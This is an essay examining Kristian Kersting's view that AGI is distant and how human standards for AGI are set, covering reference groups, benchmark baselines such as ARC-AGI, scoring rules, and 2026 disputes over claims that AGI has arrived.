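# Human intelligence as the standard for artificial general intelligence, and whether its diversity and quality put it far out of reach

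## Kersting's claim and how it can be read

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do the range of cognitive work that people do. Definitions differ on how well it must do that work. In *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, applies the term to systems that learn and act flexibly across contexts, much as humans do. No such systems existed at the time. The network adds that some definitions require only functional intelligence, while others require conscious experience.

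Most definitions of AGI use human intelligence as the standard, so anyone who calls AGI near or distant assumes something about which people the machine must equal, at which tasks, and how closely. In March 2025, the German computer scientist Kristian Kersting called it distant, citing the "diversity and quality" of human intelligence.

Kersting is professor of artificial intelligence and machine learning at the Technical University of Darmstadt and a fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to *Vernünftige Künstliche Intelligenz* (Kersting, 2025), the abstract of a talk in Giessen, he also co-directs the Hessian Center for Artificial Intelligence (hessian.AI), leads a research area at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and is a spokesman for the research cluster "Reasonable AI". He put seed money into Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg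 company that develops AI for firms and public authorities, and the company funds a laboratory that he heads (Lüber, 2025, *We are at the very forefront of research*). These ties matter because Kersting accuses the heads of the large AI companies of talking up AGI to protect their investments. His own investment gives him no obvious reason to want AGI to arrive late, but it gives him a stake in the smaller, specialised models that he tends to defend against giant ones.

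### The remark of March 2025

Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’*, an article for the news agency AFP, contrasted company leaders' forecasts with academics' doubts. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, had written a month earlier that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, had said that AGI could come "as early as 2026". Neither committed to a date, since Amodei gave only the earliest year. Barfield quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, among the doubters. LeCun denied that anyone would reach human level just by enlarging language models (neural networks trained to predict text, the core of most current general-purpose AI systems). Barfield also cited an AAAI survey in which over three-quarters of respondents thought it unlikely that scaling up current approaches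 would produce AGI.

Kersting told Barfield that AI companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He thought their warnings of danger help them, because a public that believes only the company can control the technology will come to depend on the company. He said he "can understand" fears of an AI that slips out of control, which reminded him of Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom and then cannot stop it. But he considered human intelligence "so outstanding" in its "diversity and quality" that computers would match it only after "a long time, if ever". He was far more worried about harm from AI already in use, such as discrimination.

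The part about computers matching human intelligence is Barfield's paraphrase. The link to AGI is also his, since the term does not appear in the words he quotes. Kersting himself gave a reason and a judgment about timing, without a number. He offered both as grounds for worrying less about runaway machines, but they support that conclusion less well than they seem to. Barfield illustrates the fear with an imagined AI so bent on making paperclips that it turns all matter into them. Such a machine would need great power, but it would not have to equal people at everything they do. The remark is therefore better evidence of Kersting's view of AGI than of the size of the risk.

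Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, explained the split to Barfield by saying that researchers who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies. By the same reasoning, doubters are more likely to stay in universities, so the share of optimists in either place is weak evidence of who is right.

### The reasons he gave in 2023

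Before chatbots brought AGI into the news, Kersting (2018) expressed a similar view in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, writing that no machine of the day came close to the "breadth and depth of human intelligence". He did not argue for this claim, since his subject was how to combine machine learning with hand-written reasoning. His list of open problems gives some idea of what he found missing. He wanted machines that learn with less data and less help, offer guarantees, and learn about the world as rapidly and flexibly as humans.

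Kersting gave his reasons at a press briefing on 1 December 2023. Science Media Center Germany's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz* (2023) is the German transcript. Asked what stood between current systems and AGI, he began with touch, meaning the ability to grasp and shape things. He said people who work in robotics have great respect for that problem. He then mentioned playing the cello and the violin. A machine might need extra training for each instrument, he said, but a single system would have to be able to do all of it. Later he added cooking, and driving a car after brief training. He said people always laugh when he points out that a system cannot bake a pizza, but teaching a machine to bake one is not so easy.

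Kersting was less impressed by mathematics, although rumours about an unpublished OpenAI algorithm had just got the field talking about it. He thought social norms were harder, because somebody has to decide what a perfect world would be. He also doubted that learning alone would suffice, and thought that more was missing than had been achieved. He imagined separate centres, somewhat as in humans, with one system regulating another.

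He attached no measurements to these examples, although according to the DFG, the German research funder, one of his cluster's laboratories will build tests from cognitive science to track the cluster's progress. The examples also involve quite different difficulties. A better robot hand would help with the pizza but not with social norms, where the difficulty is that people disagree. The demand for a single system restricts how a machine may acquire these abilities, but doesn't add a new one.

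Holger Hoos, an AI researcher at Aachen on the same panel, saw no clear advantage in building every skill into one machine and said that specialised tools can be much better for particular purposes. He also defined AGI more narrowly in one respect, as AI that equals or exceeds people across the whole *intellectual* range. That definition excludes much of the cello example and most of the pizza example. The moderator asked Kersting whether an AI could lack all fingertip feeling and still surpass us in many mental fields. Kersting replied by discussing definitions and did not say whether lacking hands would disqualify it.

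Kersting also said at the briefing that people treated chess as a large part of the question of whether machines were intelligent until a machine mastered it, and that mathematics had now taken its place. This complicates his position because it applies to his own examples too. If baking a pizza stops counting as a sign of intelligence once a robot can do it, his prediction of "a long time, if ever" will hold whatever engineers build.

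He also warned against defining AGI by humans alone, because there might be systems that do things differently from us, and he was not sure that anyone would recognise an AGI. He had made a similar point in Goethe-Institut's *I don’t see why machines can’t be creative*, an undated interview from the early days of hessian.AI, where he argued that self-driving cars modelled on human drivers would leave us with just as many traffic jams and accidents. His 2025 remark is slightly at odds with this, since it makes human intelligence the standard to be equalled. Perhaps the two are consistent if people are, as he said in the interview, the best example of intelligence we have, but not a pattern that a machine must copy.

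### What "if ever" could mean

At the briefing Kersting distinguished two definitions of AGI and doubted each for different reasons. Under the first, which he said he knew from his reading, AGI is a system that solves any task anyone can think of, then the next one, and so on without end. He concluded that no such system can exist, because many questions have no single right answer and logic shows that some statements may be true although we will never find a proof. The second definition requires only that a system solve every task that a human, perhaps the most intelligent human, can solve. The argument from logic does not apply to this definition, because people cannot prove the unprovable either, so a machine with the same limit could still match them.

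Kersting also raised a legal objection to the second definition. Germany forbids human cloning, and he saw no difference between cloning in biological material and in silicon, so in his opinion nobody there is allowed to build an AGI. He said he would be interested to hear how lawyers see this. The legal argument is speculative, but it shows that "never" need not be a technical prediction. AGI might never be built because people forbid it or see no point in it. Kersting himself saw no sense in building one and was interested instead in what intelligence is.

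Kersting came closest to giving a date in his closing statement, when he said he would not see AGI in his lifetime on the "very grand" definition. He received his doctorate in 2006, so this probably means decades, though his qualification leaves open the possibility that a less grand form of AGI could arrive sooner.

Kersting shows little sign of believing that machines are barred in principle from human abilities. In the Goethe-Institut interview he said he did not see why machines could not be creative, though he conceded that an artificial Jeff Koons would need much more work. He left open whether machines could be conscious, arguing that nobody has a measurable definition of consciousness. He was even more confident in his 2018 paper, which he ended by claiming that computation gives us a language in which we can fully understand how to achieve intelligent behaviour in machines. Given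 these statements, "if ever" looks more like a refusal to promise success than a claim that success is impossible.

### Whether he has changed his mind

Kersting still objects to the industry's methods almost as strongly as before. Two days before the AFP article appeared, Lüber published an interview in which Kersting questioned whether ever bigger models were the best approach and asked for "AI enlightenment" in place of an "AI religion". In a later talk in Frankfurt, which hessian.AI reported in *KI verändert alles*, he gave as a reason that the supply of data is not growing as fast as the models' need for it, while energy use and the concentration of computing power are both rising. This is an argument against trying to reach AGI by building ever bigger models, and it leaves other routes open, including his own cluster's, which combines learning with symbolic reasoning.

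He does revise his views of particular systems. TU Darmstadt's *‘A sports car at half price’* (2025) reports that he regarded DeepSeek-R1 as a turning point. This Chinese language model did about as well as established ones on fewer resources. Kersting went further in *Huge opportunities and real challenges*, a short statement from March 2026, writing that AI systems "no longer just talk, they act". He wrote that an agent (a program that carries out a task step by step on its own) will find a hotel bill and submit it when told to, whatever the bill's format. He said this fulfilled a 1959 dream of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon.

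That is a real shift from 2023, when he complained that most systems could not interact with the world and change it. He meant physical changes, though, such as baking, and an agent that files a bill does not make them. He also warned that an agent tidying an inbox might irrevocably delete five years of email. He wrote nothing about AGI or human-level intelligence in March 2026, so the statement neither repeats the forecast nor withdraws it. It should not be taken as his last word either, since he joined a panel on the future of language models that August, in Science Media Center Germany's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026).

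### The terms and the argument

The *human standard* is the human performance a machine must reach to count as human-level under a given definition. It depends on the *reference group*, the people whose performance sets the standard, and this group differs across Kersting's examples. Most adults could learn to make a pizza, but few play the cello well. At Frankfurt, Kersting found AI-composed music in the style of Wagner pleasant but short of the composer's genius, a comparison in which the reference group is Wagner alone.

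"Diversity" covers both breadth and variety. *Breadth* is the range of abilities found together in one person or system, and most of the 2023 examples concern it. *Variety* is the differences between people, cultures and groups in how they think and what they produce. Kersting comes closer to this second meaning when he asks who decides what a perfect world is, or names "human diversity" among the ingredients of his research programme. A machine that did everything competently but always in the same manner would have great breadth and little variety.

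*Quality* is how well a person or machine does a task, and it too has parts. One is reliability, the concern raised by the deleted emails. In TU Darmstadt's *The future of artificial intelligence*, Kersting likewise pointed out that the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go is still easy to defeat. Another part is the depth that the best people reach, with Wagner as the example. A third is how little experience a learner needs, which Kersting had already listed as an open problem in 2018.

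With these senses fixed, his sentence expands into an argument. The following is a reconstruction; Kersting has not set it out in this form.

1. A machine counts as AGI only if it matches human intelligence.
2. Human intelligence is diverse, in breadth, in variety or in both.
3. Human intelligence is of high quality.
4. Diversity and quality are both hard to reproduce in a machine.
5. Therefore AGI will take a long time, or may never come.

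Premise 1 does not specify the reference group or level (see "How a human standard for AGI is set"). It also assumes that the standard stays fixed as machines improve, which the chess example gives reason to doubt (see "Whether the human standard stays fixed"). Premise 2 could be false if human intelligence is a collection of specialized skills with less range than we suppose (see "Whether human intelligence is general").

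The conclusion depends most on premise 4, which needs separate evidence for each kind of difficulty. The sections on breadth and variety test it together with premise 2, and the section on quality tests it together with premise 3. Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion does not follow without a further assumption about speed, because a hard problem can be solved quickly once enough people and money are devoted to it. The evidence on that assumption is in "How long machines take to pass human performance". Supporting the words "or may never come" also requires an obstacle that time and effort would not remove, and "Whether matching human intelligence may be impossible" discusses the possible obstacles.

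## How a human standard for AGI is set

Anyone who claims that a machine has or has not reached human level makes four choices, often without stating them. They choose the reference group, the tasks, the pass mark (how well the machine must do against that group) and the aggregation rule, which turns scores on many tasks into one verdict. Kersting's remark specifies none of them. Neither does the informal definition that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel made popular, in which AGI is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, object that this definition leaves two questions unanswered, "what tasks?" and "which people?". Legg is one of the paper's authors, who are all from Google DeepMind.

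### Which people

The human score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, varies greatly with the reference group. The puzzles come from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests to track progress toward AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no schooling or language, only basic notions such as counting and symmetry.

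Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that the foundation tested 407 people from many occupations between November 2024 and May 2025. They worked on candidate puzzles alone at a computer, for at least $115 a session plus $5 for every puzzle they solved, and succeeded in 62% of attempts at a test grid. The foundation then dropped any puzzle on which fewer than two people had succeeded. For the finished benchmark, the paper reports a success rate of 66% by test grid and 75% by puzzle. A lower figure also circulated in spring 2025. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an average of 60% for "typical humans off the street".

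Yet people can also be credited with a score of 100%, because every puzzle in the benchmark was solved by at least two testers. The foundation kept only puzzles that met this condition, so the score was guaranteed. Even without the condition, a group would do far better than its members. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of solving any given puzzle, independently of the others. The chance that at least two out of ten solve it is 1 − 0.4¹⁰ − 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹, or about 99.8%. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, but the effect is still large. *H-ARC* (2024) reports a similar effect for the first ARC set, where about ten randomly assigned people from the internet tried each puzzle. Of those puzzles, 98.8% were solved by at least one person and over 90% by at least three.

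In May 2025 the choice of human baseline did not affect the verdict on machines, because the best models scored about 3% and failed by any standard. It mattered by November 2026, when ARC Prize's results list showed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, far above the average tester but below what the testers solved collectively. It is therefore correct to say both that the model beats humans at these puzzles and that it fails at puzzles humans can solve. The same happened with the first ARC set in late 2024. A preview of OpenAI's o3 model reached 88%, which Chollet and colleagues describe as above the nominal human baseline, although two people who had tried the hidden puzzles had scored 97% and 98%.

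Chollet and colleagues found no clear relation between a person's score and their occupation, programming skill or experience with puzzles. Background would matter on a test of law or medicine, so anyone setting a human standard has to choose between ordinary adults and trained experts for each kind of task.

Kersting's examples imply several reference groups, but the "diversity and quality" of human intelligence most naturally refers to what people can do collectively, so the reference group is humanity as a whole. That standard is legitimate, but no individual meets it, so a machine could outdo every individual person and still never meet it.

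### How researchers collect the human score

A human standard is only as reliable as the human baseline behind it, and some baselines rest on little data. For years the human score on the hidden puzzles of the first ARC set came from the two testers just mentioned. Other researchers tested online workers on the public puzzles, but Chollet and colleagues note that these studies differed in who took part, how motivated they were, how much time they had and what interface they used.

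*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models know about chemistry and biology, calls on developers to report how many people took the test, their qualifications, and how they were recruited. Developers should also state what resources these people could use and how their test differed from the machine's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether "above expert level" means better than forty specialists or better than four. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable gaps in what the companies disclosed. The comparison covers one field and only three reports, so it is a weak guide to AI testing in general.

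People and machines should also take the test under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), again from Google DeepMind, calls for giving both the same instructions, answer format and tools. This is hard because companies now sell models together with search, code execution and other aids. If a system can look up historical events, a test of its memory for history becomes a test of its ability to search. The paper still recommends testing the whole system, since outsiders often cannot separate the model from its aids. It acknowledges the awkward consequence that adding a tool can count as making the system more intelligent, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

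Excluding people who fail also changes a baseline. ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's newer test, consists of small games without instructions, and its scores take account of how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it. The baseline therefore describes a typical successful player, who is probably better than a typical player. The sample is respectable, with 458 participants according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

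### Which tasks

The biggest disagreement over tasks is whether AGI must be able to do physical ones. Kersting listed touch first among the things current systems lacked, and a strict reading of his examples would require AGI to be able to bake. Most formal definitions reject this requirement. Morris and colleagues hold that physical skill makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI. They allow that a machine may need a body to learn some things about the world, in which case robotics would help achieve AGI but still not be part of its definition.

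Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, also leave out motor skill and touch, because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. They take their list of abilities from a psychological model of human intelligence but drop six of its sixteen abilities, all six physical or sensory, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026).

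*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives a single sensory and motor domain half the weight in its measure of generality. The other half is the average score across the cognitive domains (quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning). It rates a system 0, 0.5 or 1 in each domain, so a system with full marks in reasoning and no ability to sense or move would score 0.5. Hendrycks's scale, by contrast, deducts nothing for a lack of motor skill. Neither weighting is based on a measurement. LAPITHS cites evidence that the body is central to human thought, which may well be true of people but doesn't establish how much a machine needs a body.

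Burnell and colleagues take a middle position. Their list of abilities includes control of a body or robotic parts but does not cover touch, smell or the sense of temperature in any detail. They say these senses could be very useful to a system that helps with cooking, but leave them out for now because their importance for intelligence is unclear. Kersting's pizza example falls almost exactly between the abilities they include and those they leave out.

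A second disagreement is about whether the tasks should be elementary or useful. A psychologist's test isolates one ability, such as holding a row of digits in mind, so that a failure shows which ability is missing. Morris and colleagues prefer tasks that people value in real life, including social and artistic ones, even if these are hard to score automatically. They also insist on tasks that require learning a new skill and recognizing when to ask for help. No designer can anticipate every use of a general system, so a test made up only of familiar tasks would miss the ability most needed for unfamiliar ones. For the same reason, they think no fixed list of tasks can be complete and testers should keep adding new ones.

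### How high a pass mark

A percentile means little without knowing who is in the sample. The world's median adult reads no Finnish, so a program that understands a few words of it beats the median. The median Finnish reader is a much harder standard. Morris and colleagues therefore compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill.

A standard built from medians is also stricter than the standard of an ordinary person, though the two are easily confused. Burnell and colleagues propose ten broad mental faculties and consider a system that scores above the human median on all ten. They describe it as matching the capabilities of at least half the sample, which is true of each faculty separately, but few people would pass such a test. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. The share is higher in practice because human abilities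 tend to go together. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one person in eleven would pass. Passing would therefore make a machine better rounded than most adults, and a machine could fail on one faculty and might still resemble many of them.

A human standard for AGI also depends on how much help the machine may have. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, at the level of the top tenth of skilled people because it draws better than most people. In practice, they say, it may reach only the middle of the range, since most users cannot write the instructions that produce its best work. They judge a system by what it can do, even if no one has deployed it, because law or caution might keep a capable system out of use. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about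 AGI, criticises Hendrycks's definition for not stating whether performance under a human's prompting is enough. This omission matters more as people give machines longer jobs, because a machine that needs an expert to guide it cannot do the job in the expert's place.

### How to combine the scores

Suppose a system scores 300, 250, 180, 90 and 10 on five abilities, on scales where the median adult scores 100. Its plain average is 166, so it seems to be well above human level. If we cap every score at 100, on the view that superhuman arithmetic cannot make up for a missing memory, the average falls to 80. The geometric mean of the capped scores (the fifth root of their product) is about 62, because a very low score reduces this kind of mean sharply. If we judge the system by its weakest score, it gets 10. With the pass mark at 100, the system passes on the plain average and fails on the other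 three rules.

The rules also disagree about what counts as progress:

| Aggregation rule | Original scores | Best score rises from 300 to 400 | Weakest score rises from 10 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 166 | 186 | 174 |
| Average capped at 100 | 80 | 80 | 88 |
| Geometric mean of capped scores | 62 | 62 | 85 |
| Weakest score | 10 | 10 | 50 |

A company that reports the plain average raises its score most by improving its system where it is already strong, but those improvements don't raise the score under the other rules.

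In this example, the cap affects the result more than the choice of mean does. Without the cap, even the geometric mean is 104, which is a pass. Uncapped scores also rely on ratios such as "three times the median", which often have no clear meaning. Someone who remembers twice as many digits as another person does not have twice the memory in any useful sense, and a different scale would give a different average. Many definitions use a cruder rule, that a system must match people at "most" tasks. The system in the example meets this rule because it matches people on three of the five abilities.

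The right rule depends on what the verdict is for. If an employer can divide the work among several tools and people, one weakness matters little and strengths can reasonably count for more. If a single system must do a job alone that requires all five abilities, its weakest ability will often decide whether it succeeds. Kersting demanded a single system and stressed the diversity of human intelligence, and both favor a rule under which strengths cannot make up for weaknesses. Someone who cares about diversity can hardly accept the plain average, since it would count a system with one enormous talent as AGI.

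### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues sort AI systems by performance and generality instead of setting a single threshold. Their lowest level for AI, "Emerging", means equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at least the 90th, and "Virtuoso" at least the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A system at any of these levels may be narrow, performing a clearly defined task, or general, performing a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was narrow and "Superhuman". In September 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals were general but only "Emerging", because they wrote short essays competently but did worse at most other tasks.

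"Levels of AGI" treats "Competent AGI" as the closest match to what most people have meant by AGI. It requires a system to reach the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. This standard is demanding because the skilled adults are different people for each task. The comparison group for English is people who write it fluently, the group for accounts includes accountants, and hardly anyone belongs to most of the groups. A system that met the standard would have a wider range of skills than any individual, although it would only have to match the median skilled adult in each one.

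"Levels of AGI" does not specify what share of tasks a system must pass to count as an AGI. It suggests that the share will be very high but probably below 100%, because people are inconsistent too and we still call them generally intelligent. Yet it also says that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. Taken literally, a few such tasks would disqualify a system that passes nearly everything else. The two statements are consistent only if testers ignore rare or peculiar failures. The paper does suggest that some failures are too specialised to matter in practice, but it does not explain how to recognise them.

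Later writers have adjusted the scheme. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and tests, calls the fourth level "Exceptional" in its version of the table. It also reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to treating generality as a choice between narrow and general, and propose five levels of it for AI agents. Their objection seems sound, since a system that handles forty kinds of work differs from one that handles four, yet the original table puts both somewhere between its two columns.

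Burnell and colleagues, again including Legg and Morris, changed more. Their ten faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, roughly an American high-school education, rather than with people skilled at the task. This lowers the standard considerably for specialised work. Instead of giving a single verdict, a tester would report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty, with an estimate of the uncertainty.

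A profile of this kind avoids arbitrarily combining scores, but anyone who has to decide whether AGI has arrived must then choose their own way to combine them. The authors do say that a system that lags behind people in any faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence, which is close to judging a system by its weakest score. The framework is still a plan, since the profiles in the paper belong to imaginary systems and the authors find large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

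### A test based on psychology

Hendrycks and his 32 co-authors want to measure AGI with a single number. The group includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. They require an AGI to equal or surpass the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides intelligence into broad abilities, and these into many narrow ones. Psychologists derived the theory from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate.

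The authors adapt it into ten abilities and give each a weight of 10%. Each ability then has parts with their own weights. General knowledge, for instance, consists of commonsense, science, social science, history and culture, at 2% each. The authors supply descriptions of tasks and sample questions instead of a fixed set of test items, so that anyone can check a system by hand and developers have less to train for. They gave two OpenAI models these scores, out of ten for each ability:

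| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (%) | 27 | 57 |

The total is an average of capped scores, so a system can earn no more than ten points for mathematics. The table gives little support for concluding that GPT-5 had come more than halfway to AGI, or that another such jump would nearly reach it. Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories, which means learning something new and still knowing it later. With a geometric mean, that zero would make both totals zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that Hendrycks's total is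 an arithmetic mean and proposes a different measure.

However, the choice of mean does not affect whether a system counts as an AGI. The pass mark is 100%, and an average of capped scores reaches 100% only when every score does. Under Hendrycks's rule, the weakest score therefore decides whether a system is an AGI, even though totals below 100% behave like an average. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reads the definition the same way and concludes that the systems of 2025 fail it.

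That framework also praises the definition for stating its reference group precisely. The praise is partly deserved, because Hendrycks and colleagues rule out the combined knowledge of all educated people as a standard, wanting "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". But their sample questions include the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Plenty of well-educated adults would miss one of these, and others have little musical ability or have forgotten their calculus. A real graduate might well score below 100%. If so, the pass mark describes an educated person with no gaps. Burnell and colleagues make the related complaint that existing efforts of this kind lack solid comparisons with human performance.

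### OpenAI's economic definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is the shortest of these definitions and the most open to interpretation. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best in each trade. Morris and colleagues assume a demanding standard, since they place the definition near their "Virtuoso" level, at the 99th percentile.

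"Most" also needs a unit, such as occupations, tasks, hours or wages. In the example with five abilities, the system outperforms people on three, which is most of them by number. But if the other two account for 60% of all wages, the system falls short when measured by wages. It is also unclear whether physical labour counts, though a great deal of paid work requires it. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include it, given that the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

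The economic definition has the advantages of ignoring how a system works inside and focusing on what people demonstrably care about, namely who does the work and who gets paid. Morris and colleagues object that some parts of intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional understanding, may have no clear price. They add that a system creates economic value only once someone uses it, and that employers may hold back for legal or ethical reasons. The economic standard could therefore lag behind what machines can do. Machines could also meet it early if a narrow set of abilities covers most paid work, in which case Kersting's cellist would be irrelevant.

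### The claim that AGI is already here

Two public disputes in 2026 depended on these choices. In February, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a comment by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They argue that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent", according to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

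The authors reject any single decisive test. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they look at evidence in three tiers of increasing difficulty. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, which Turing's test required. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans ever achieve. The authors think that leading language models have reached the first two tiers and that general intelligence does not require the third.

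Chen and colleagues argue mainly that fairness requires judging machines as we judge people. We credit other people with general intelligence after a conversation or because of what they have achieved, without first testing them on ten abilities. This works for people because their abilities tend to go together, so we can trust an olympiad medallist to remember what happened last week. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics on Hendrycks's test and none for storing new memories. When abilities are that uneven, success in one area is much weaker evidence about the others, so judging machines as we judge people is generous to them. This does not refute Chen and colleagues, who may think that a system can be generally intelligent despite a serious gap. They and Hendrycks's group could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about whether a system is generally intelligent.

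Some of the replies were about terminology. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticizes the comment for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and describes the question itself as a bigger problem than the answer. The criticism of the wording has some merit, since the first term could apply to a broadly capable system with gaps, while many people use the second for a machine that can do everything a person can.

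*Nature* also printed critical letters, including *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). In another, Vannacci argued that the comment treats human minds and language models as two black boxes to be compared by their outputs. He considers this symmetry false because people built the models and know their operating principles. His later essay, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, adds that our ignorance about human thought does not entitle us to claim the same ignorance about machines. His objection bears on whether good performance proves intelligence. It would not change the result under a definition like that of Morris and colleagues, which deliberately considers only what a system can do. Knowing that a model predicts text also does not show which tasks it can perform, so one still has to test it.

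The September dispute began when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, as Revell reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6* (2026). OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, and another 400,000 were on the way. TechSpot counted this as Huang's second such declaration of the year in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had spoken of the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

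The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal on AGI, responded within days in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). It noted that neither man had named a definition, test or threshold. It added that no test of AGI is generally accepted, so it compared Astra's results against the many tests that researchers have proposed. Some results were very strong, such as 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. Others were middling, such as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, and it found no direct test of Astra for several other abilities.

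The society also distinguished Astra from related models. At about the same time, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. Crediting one system with the achievements of several would repeat, for machines, the mistake of comparing a single person with a whole panel.

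Marcus replied to Huang that such a claim needs a clear definition and convincing evidence, as the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reported in *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI*. He pointed to a test he had devised with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. It has ten very different tasks, and the two men agreed to treat success at eight or more as strong evidence that a system's intelligence is general. A similar list Marcus made in 2022 included understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without errors and turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols.

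One merit of Marcus's test is that he published the pass mark before the dispute began. The test counts the tasks passed, so a system can fail two completely and still meet the mark. Hendrycks's definition, which Marcus also signed, allows no failures. The two positions are consistent because passing Marcus's test is strong evidence of generality rather than proof of AGI, but a system could pass one standard and fail the other. Some of the 2022 tasks are also hard for people. Most adults cannot write a 10,000-line program, let alone one without errors. Morris and colleagues also suggested that passing the tasks may not show that a system is AGI, even though failing them may show that it isn't.

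ARC Prize wrote of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", though it had the best reason to make that claim. Astra had just scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in one set-up. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No finite set of games could show that a system has this ability. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations people face.

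Astra's score also depended on the test conditions. It scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects, and higher in a set-up that preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article in The Next Web, emphasised this difference. The higher score is less suspicious than the headline suggests, because human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard set-up is fairer for comparing different companies' models, but not obviously for comparing a model with a person.

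None of the formal definitions supported Huang and Brockman in September, though not all of them counted firmly against them. The levels proposed by Morris and colleagues still lacked an agreed set of tasks. Hendrycks's test would have required full marks in every ability, including the one in which GPT-5 scored zero. In November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the scores that Hendrycks's group had published a year earlier. The natural standard for Brockman was OpenAI's charter, which would have required evidence that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work. A 41.4% success rate on AutomationBench does not show this, and how far short it falls is unclear without human results on the same tasks.

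## Whether human intelligence is general

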